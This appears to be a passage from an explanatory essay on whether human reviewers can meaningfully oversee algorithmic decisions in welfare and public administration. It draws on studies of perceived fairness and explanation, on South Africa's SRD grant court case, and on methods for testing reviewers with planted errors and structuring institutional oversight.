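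Accepting responsibility also means more when the person knows what she is accepting. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal that a person "of sufficiently high standing" could accept responsibility in advance for what military robots do. Some makers of self-driving cars have similarly promised to accept responsibility for accidents. A general or a car company can study the risks and refuse to go ahead, but a caseworker who has never learned that four flags in five are wrong cannot make that judgment.

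In the invented benefits office, reviewers with 40 minutes per claim refuse 300 honest people, and reviewers with 5 minutes refuse 700. The manager who shortened the reviews is mainly responsible for the extra 400 refusals. A reviewer who takes the job still has a duty to use her five minutes well and to tell the office that five minutes is too short. It would be unfair to blame her for harm that continues after managers ignore such a warning, as Sandra Palmen's superiors did in the Dutch tax administration.

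### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People affected by a decision may not ask how a human reached it, because they think they already know. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this with about 400 people online. Participants rated how well they understood the way either a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. Half did so straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to make people realise how little they know. Two similar experiments asked about job interviews and medical scans.

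| Who or what makes the assessment | Understanding (1–7), rated straight away | Understanding, rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm, for defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm, for job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm, for scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had not tried to explain the process thought they understood judges much better than algorithms, but the difference almost disappeared among those who had tried. A gap of 0.8 points remained between recruiters and algorithms, so people may actually understand something about how recruiters choose.

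Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that a judge does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting reoffending and others that ordinary people are bad at it. Trying to explain how a judge predicts reoffending lowered the first group's ratings by 1.38 points and the second group's by 0.48, because the second group had been less confident to begin with. When participants tried to explain an algorithm instead, what they had heard about ordinary people made no clear difference.

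The experiments compared a judge with an algorithm, not with a judge who sees an algorithm's score, and the participants were not waiting for a decision about themselves. But if people think about a judge with a score as they do about any other judge, they will feel that they understand a decision because a judge signed it, even when they do not, and may see less need to ask for reasons. The same researchers found in three further experiments that people demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms.

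### How a human's presence affects perceived fairness

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared decisions made by an algorithm alone with decisions made by a human and an algorithm together. They based the study on a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals in Amsterdam, and first interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists. The interviews suggested that it mattered whether a human took part in the decision, what type of model was used, and where the data came from.

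The researchers then varied human involvement, the type of model and the source of the data in scenarios they gave to 223 people online. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and the fairness of the process. They rated a human and algorithm together more highly than the algorithm alone, especially on ability and benevolence. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect by itself. The human's presence seems to have made the process look fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and honest. This explanation is less certain because it rests on correlations between participants' answers.

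Two earlier studies, one of them by some of the same researchers, found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a human supervised an algorithm's decisions. When a human's presence does reassure people, it may do so without good reason, because a scenario cannot show whether the official would catch any mistakes. A city could raise its fairness ratings by announcing that an official makes every decision, even if the official approved whatever the algorithm suggested. Yurrita and colleagues also found signs that whether participants agreed with the rental rules influenced how honest they thought the decision-maker was, and so how fair they found the process.

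### When an explanation shifts responsibility

Giving people reasons might correct these impressions, but Lima and colleagues argue that it can also shift responsibility onto the person judged. They are concerned with explanations that a system generates after a decision, which often describe what would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have lent her the money if her income had been £2,000 higher.

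Their argument starts from the tracing condition, which requires that someone understand the system. An explanation appears to give the applicant this understanding, and advice about her income appears to give her control over the next result. If the bank refuses her again, other people may blame her because she knew what to change, even though she may have no way of earning more. The explanation may also give her a false sense of understanding. Some image-recognition systems, for instance, highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most but don't show how they used them. The designer decides which explanation she gets and can choose one that draws attention away from the designer's own choices.

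Lima and colleagues predict that an explanation could lead people to blame the person refused. This is plausible, but they do not report an experiment that shows it. They still want designers to explain decisions, and they recommend using models simple enough for people to follow from the start and testing explanations on the people who will receive them.

An explanation can help or burden the person who receives it, depending on what they can do with it. Suppose the benefits office refuses a claim because an employer reported wages of £4,120 instead of £412. If the office tells the claimant this and lets her send a payslip, it gives her some control. But if it tells her to get the employer to correct the record and will do nothing until then, it makes her responsible for an error in data she cannot change.

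### What a real power to object requires

The claimant with the misplaced decimal point needs notice, sent in a way that will reach her, that the office has refused her claim and that she can object. Michigan's unemployment agency, whose online questionnaires went unread, did not provide such notice.

She also needs reasons specific to her case. If the office writes only that her claim was "high risk", she does not know which document would help. If it tells her that her employer reported £4,120 for March, she can find the payslip for that month. The office can give her the figure it relied on without revealing the rest of the model, though it may worry that detailed reasons will help fraudsters.

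The person who hears a claimant's objection must be able to accept her payslip, correct the figure and pay the claim even if the score stays high. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR includes a right to express one's point of view and contest certain automated decisions, but this right is of little use if the reviewer can only check that the office copied the score correctly.

Finally, the claimant and the reviewer both need time, because she may have to wait for her employer to send a payslip and the reviewer has to read it. The office must also decide before she falls behind with the rent, or pay her in the meantime.

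Even a good objection procedure cannot make up for careless first decisions. With five-minute reviews, the office refuses 900 claims, 700 of them honest. If everyone objected and each objection took 40 minutes, the office would spend 600 hours on objections, more than the 583 it saved by shortening the reviews. The saving therefore depends on most people not objecting. If only a tenth of the honest claimants objected, and the office judged their claims as well as it would have in a full review, it would correct about 40 refusals. Another 360 people whom the office would have paid after a full review would get nothing.

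### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly eight million people. The system that screens applicants checks whether their income is above a limit, which was R624 a month at the time of the court case. It makes no predictions, but people it wrongly excludes have the same difficulty objecting as people given a wrong score by a predictive algorithm.

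The grants agency, SASSA, checked applicants against government records, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, and asked banks how much money each applicant had received. It counted any deposit as income, so a woman could lose a month's grant because her brother sent her R700 to pass on to their mother.

She had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but she could not submit evidence that was not in her application, which had accepted only the documents it asked for. The tribunal's members had formal authority to overturn the refusal but could not look at her brother's message explaining the payment. They would probably reach the same answer as the computer because they had the same facts.

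Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules. The government replied that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud and that the bank check was the most reliable test available. It said people without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their chief. It conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and argued that a wider one would deal with wrongful exclusions.

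In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria agreed that the government needed safeguards but found these unfair and unreasonable. He struck down the rules for the database and bank checks, ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and held that "income" means money received regularly. He changed the appeal rule by deleting "not", so that applicants may submit new evidence. He found that a better appeal would not be enough, because people would have to wait too long for it.

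The government had argued that applicants should keep their details in its databases up to date. Twala called this "absurd", because the databases belong to the government. The government was trying to make people responsible for data they did not control, which is the kind of shift that Lima and colleagues warn about. Twala also objected that officials had no proper rule to follow when the bank and the databases disagreed, and he did not treat human discretion as the solution.

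It is hard to tell how many people the automated checks wrongly excluded. Approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which would have excluded many people however they applied.

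The High Court allowed the government to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the campaigners told the judges that the databases had an error rate of 33 per cent and that the tribunal rejected 99 per cent of appeals. The court has not ruled on these figures. Even if the tribunal did reject 99 per cent of appeals, that would not show that 99 per cent of the refusals were correct, because the tribunal could not consider the evidence most likely to change its mind.

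The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges questioned whether it was fair to make people who cannot afford a phone apply online (Damons, *South Africa*, 2026). They had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and postponed its plans for a permanent replacement until the court decides. In South Africa, an appeal ordinarily suspends the order being appealed, so the government does not have to make the changes yet.

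## How an institution can test and repair its oversight

An institution can test whether its reviewers are able to correct mistakes by giving them cases whose right answers it knows and counting how many they get right. It does not have to wait for a court ruling. Auditors are more used to checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two methods. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The invented benefits office could tick all three even if its reviewers caught no errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running a test when a checklist leaves doubt.

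### A test in four steps

The office starts by recording what reviewers decide without the algorithm, ideally before switching it on. If the algorithm is already in use, the office can hide the flag on some flagged claims, chosen at random, and mix them with unflagged ones so that reviewers cannot tell which were flagged. ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, advises writing down in advance how many cases to test and what result to accept. The office should do this so that managers cannot change the standard to fit the result.

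Next, the office plants errors. About 800 of its 1,000 flags are already wrong, but nobody knows which, so it needs claims with known answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI systems that judge scientific work, and the procedure also suits human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces one known change. The office could take an old claim that investigators proved honest, put it under a new name, and raise the wages the employer reported from £640 to £940 so that the algorithm flags it. The correct payslip stays in the file, so if a reviewer refuses the claim, the office knows which error she missed.

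The office must also plant correct flags, because a reviewer who cleared everything would catch every planted error. Suppose it plants 30 wrong flags on honest claims and 30 correct flags on fraudulent ones. Reviewers as good as those in the first example would clear about 19 of the honest claims and four or five of the fraudulent ones. If they cleared the same 53 per cent of flags at random, they would clear about 16 of each.

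After a reviewer corrects a claim, the office should also track it until just before payment, in case another part of the system blocks it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes, and calls the arrangement "fictional human oversight" when they cannot.

In the third step, a second reviewer decides some of the real claims without seeing the flag or the first reviewer's decision. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes parallel review as a way to keep one person's judgement from biasing another's. Suppose the two reviewers disagree about 25 of 100 flagged claims. In 21 of these, the reviewer who saw the flag refused the claim and the other would have paid it. In the other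 four, it was the reverse. If the office assigned the roles at random, ordinary disagreement should go about equally in both directions, so a split of 21 to 4 suggests that the flag is causing refusals. An experienced investigator then has to work out who was right, and should also check some of the 75 claims on which the reviewers agreed, since both may have trusted the same wrong record.

Finally, the office compares results across groups. It can give matching claims to different reviewers, changing only whether the claimant is a tenant or a homeowner. If reviewers catch 12 of 15 planted errors for homeowners and 6 of 15 for tenants, the gap may still be due to chance. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 6 times in 100 even if reviewers were equally likely to catch errors in both groups. To detect a smaller gap reliably, such as 60 per cent against 50, the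 office would need nearly 400 planted errors in each group.

### What 30 planted errors can show

Suppose the reviewers catch none of the 30 planted errors. They may have been unlucky, so the office needs to know how good they could be and still get this result. If they catch each error with probability p, and catching one has no effect on catching another, the chance of missing all 30 is

(1 − p)³⁰

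| True catch rate | Chance of catching none of 30 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Reviewers who catch one error in ten on average would miss all 30 only about 4 times in 100, and better reviewers would do so less often. The true catch rate is therefore very probably below about 10 per cent. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate that would produce such a result one time in 20, which here is 9.5 per cent. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases when there are no successes.

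The table gives the chance of the result for each catch rate. To work out the chance of each catch rate given the result, the office also has to say how likely it thought each rate was beforehand. If it thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, there is now a 96 per cent chance that the true rate is below 10 per cent.

A test with 30 planted errors can show that reviewers catch very few, but it is too small to give a precise catch rate if they catch about half. If they catch 15 of the 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent. Catching 60 of 120 would narrow the range to between 41 and 59 per cent. The test is also too small to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers get three planted errors each, one who misses all three could still have a true catch rate as high as 63 per cent, so her manager has no good grounds to discipline her.

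### Reviewers who know they are being tested

People usually read more carefully when they think someone is checking. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral conditions with an announced audit, and an office could run the same comparison on its staff. If reviewers catch 9 of 30 errors on an ordinary day and 21 of 30 when they know about the test, they have the skill but do not normally use it, perhaps because of their workload. If they catch few either way, they probably lack information or training.

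Testing staff in secret may make them feel spied on. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are. Security staff who screen X-ray images already work with similar software, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. According to TechDispatch, this keeps screeners alert as well as measuring their performance.

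A weapon is visible in the picture, but a benefits reviewer may have to telephone an employer to discover a mistake. If the employer does not exist, she will soon realise that the claim is a test, so the office needs a colleague to answer the phone as the employer. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Reviewing the 60 test claims at 40 minutes each would also take 40 hours, while real claimants wait.

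A more basic limit is that testers can plant only the errors they think of. If nobody at the office suspects that moving house wrongly raises a score, nobody will test whether reviewers notice. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues cite fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. They add that it is unclear how often to repeat a test, since a software update or a staff change may make an old result useless.

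### Institutions that have run part of such a test

No public body appears to have published a complete test of this kind on staff who review predictions about people. Allegheny County came close by accident when its system showed child abuse screeners the wrong scores. Other institutions have measured how often staff agree with the system, which is easier. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. TechDispatch cites this figure as a reason to question how independently the officers were judging, though it could also mean that the recommendations were good. Planting errors would help to distinguish between these explanations, provided that the victims were fictional, because an error in a real woman's file could leave her without protection.

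Canada's immigration department, IRCC, sorts visa applications with tools that can find an applicant eligible. IRCC (2023) assessed the impact of two such tools, which used rules written by staff and no machine learning. It says it keeps checking whether officers approve the same people as the tools, and that this ensures the tools have not introduced bias. But officers and tools may agree because they share a bias, especially when staff wrote the rules. The comparison also treats the officers' decisions as the standard, so it tests the tools and not the officers overseeing them.

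### Green's two stages

Green would require evidence before an agency starts using an algorithm. In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using it. Some uses may be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, and Green cites arguments for banning police facial recognition on these grounds. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on open, rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness at that task.

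| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans only |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Green suggests experimenting first with members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners in a laboratory. After adopting the algorithm, the agency keeps monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race.

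In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. A city could copy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. American state and federal agencies could follow the procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version addresses them.

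Green's rule would make managers answer for adopting the algorithm, so it would be harder for them to blame a reviewer for failing at a task that nobody had shown to be possible. But a short experiment cannot reveal complacency that develops over months, and a laboratory study could not have found the fall in children's injuries in the Colorado trial, which appeared only in hospital records. The rule would therefore need to allow limited trials on real cases. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the EU to require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk uses. These would produce better evidence but would be expensive for a small employer with a few dozen applicants.

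From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. According to the City of Amsterdam, the algorithm used 15 pieces of data, and an enforcement employee checked each label during the pilot. Before the pilot, the Participatieraad, a council representing the residents most affected, identified variables that might discriminate, and the developers made changes. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the pilot did well on its chosen measures, but that the city council shared the residents' concerns and the project ended.

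Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) focuses more on the results. It reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot and led the city to abandon the system. It also reports that Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had thought the early results promising. The accounts are compatible, because a pilot can meet its targets and still treat women worse. The pilot seems to have tested the algorithm more than the employees who checked its labels, but the city did act on what it learned.

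### Who checks the overseers

Johann Laux of the University of Oxford starts from the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent, biased or self-interested. He calls his approach "institutionalised distrust". Democracies hold elections, divide powers and let citizens sue the government because officials may fail or misbehave, and these precautions give citizens a reason to trust them. Laux proposes six principles for building similar precautions into human oversight:

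- Organisations justify in writing why they use a system and what they expect from it.
- Auditors and review panels serve fixed terms or rotate.
- More than one person or body takes part in oversight.
- Each overseer has a narrow mandate, so that none can monopolise decisions.
- People can challenge the institution in court.
- Organisations disclose how their oversight works and how it performed in tests.

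In the benefits office, the manager who cut reviews to five minutes should not also write the test, choose the pass mark and decide who sees the result. But auditors who rotate every year know less about the office, and involving several people will not help if they all share the organisation's bias. Laux regards the principles as a general framework for local arrangements, not a guarantee.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 briefing recommends regular external audits that examine reviewers' screens and training, how much they depend on the system, when they see its output, and whether colleagues welcome disagreement. It also recommends collecting feedback from the people affected, who may report errors that no tester thought of. This feedback will mostly reveal wrong refusals, however, because a fraudster whom the office pays has no reason to complain. The briefing also calls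 for standard measures of how well oversight performs, which would let outsiders compare institutions.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They divide oversight into layers, which they illustrate with hiring software that scores recorded interviews. The software transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, especially if English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager can spot a bad transcript and assess that applicant herself. A technician monitoring overall scores can see that a whole group's scores have shifted, and a compliance officer can judge whether the shift is unfair and stop the system. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who would do what, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Their template makes such gaps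 visible, but completing it does not show that anyone catches errors, which they accept is still difficult to test.

### Finding out why reviewers failed

Gaube and colleagues also list what a person needs in order to notice a problem and act on it, which can help an office interpret a failed test. Suppose the reviewers missed all 30 planted errors, and the office then interviews them and checks its computer logs. The numbers in the table are invented.

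| What went wrong | Errors missed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer could not open the payslip | 5 | Give reviewers access to it |
| She did not look at it or did not notice the difference | 18 | Allow more time, or show the two wage figures side by side |
| She noticed the difference but misunderstood it | 3 | Train reviewers |
| She understood it but was afraid to clear the flag | 3 | Change targets and protect reviewers who disagree |
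| She tried to clear the flag, but the system had already closed the case | 1 | Delay the refusal until the review ends |

Training is an obvious response to a bad result, but here it would address only 3 of the 30 errors.

### What to do when a test fails

An office can sometimes repair a review by changing the reviewer's task. It could ask her to decide before she sees the flag, or to establish a fact, such as whether the payslip matches the employer's report, instead of judging whether a score is right. This takes few resources and uses information the algorithm lacks. But Green warns that checking an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. The office would have to repeat the test to find out whether the new task helped.

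If that fails, the office has to change what it reviews or how it uses the prediction. The table compares the options for the office's 10,000 claims, 300 of which are fraudulent. It assumes that in all 40-minute reviews, including appeals, reviewers refuse three in eight honest claimants and clear 15 per cent of fraudulent ones.

| What the office does | Honest people refused | Frauds paid | Hours of review |
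|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 1,000 flagged claims for 5 minutes each | 700 | 100 | 83 |
| Reviews all 1,000 for 40 minutes each | 300 | 130 | 667 |
| Reviews 125 of the 200 highest-scoring claims for 40 minutes each and pays the rest | 23 | 247 | 83 |
| Raises the threshold to flag only 200 claims and reviews each for 40 minutes | 38 | 215 | 133 |
| Refuses all 1,000 flagged claims automatically, and half the people appeal | 550 | 115 | 333 |
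| Pays everyone | 0 | 300 | 0 |

Reviewing fewer claims more thoroughly would take no more time than the five-minute reviews and would spare nearly 700 honest people a refusal, but the office would pay 147 more fraudulent claims. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, concentrates its officers' time in a similar way. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool approves the eligibility of routine applicants, while complex applications go to an officer for a full manual review. Officers can overturn the tool's approvals. However, New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that found automated sorting shaped outcomes long before an officer signed a refusal.

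The office could instead rely mainly on thresholds and audits. Managers would decide how many honest people they are willing to refuse for each fraud stopped, set the threshold to match and check random samples of the results. Compared with paying everyone, flagging only the 200 highest-scoring claims and reviewing them fully stops 85 frauds and refuses 38 honest people. Extending the full review to all 1,000 stops another 85 frauds but refuses another 262 honest people, about three for each extra fraud. However, an audit usually finds a mistake only after the person has lost the money, and a better threshold doesn't help the woman who moved house twice to escape a violent partner if her score is still above it.

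If the benefits office automates openly and offers a strong appeal, claimants at least know that an algorithm decides. In Britain, where the law now allows more automated decisions, the ICO expects employers that use them in recruitment to check them for bias every month and explain applicants' right to a human review, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. This option would work badly for the benefits office because most of its flags are wrong and many people would not appeal. It would work better if the office automated only approvals, or if nearly all its flags were right. The office would also need different staff or better conditions for appeals. Otherwise, the reviewers who failed the test would decide them under the same conditions.

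The last option is to stop using the prediction. Counting every mistake equally, the office would make 300 mistakes if it paid everyone and 430 if it reviewed every flag for 40 minutes. The figure of 300 is probably too low, because more people would commit fraud once they learned that nobody was checking. Few governments would accept paying claims without any checks. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine argue that an institution should not use a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. But withdrawing a prediction can also do harm. More children might be injured, for example, if the county in the Colorado trial gave up its score because staff rarely followed it.
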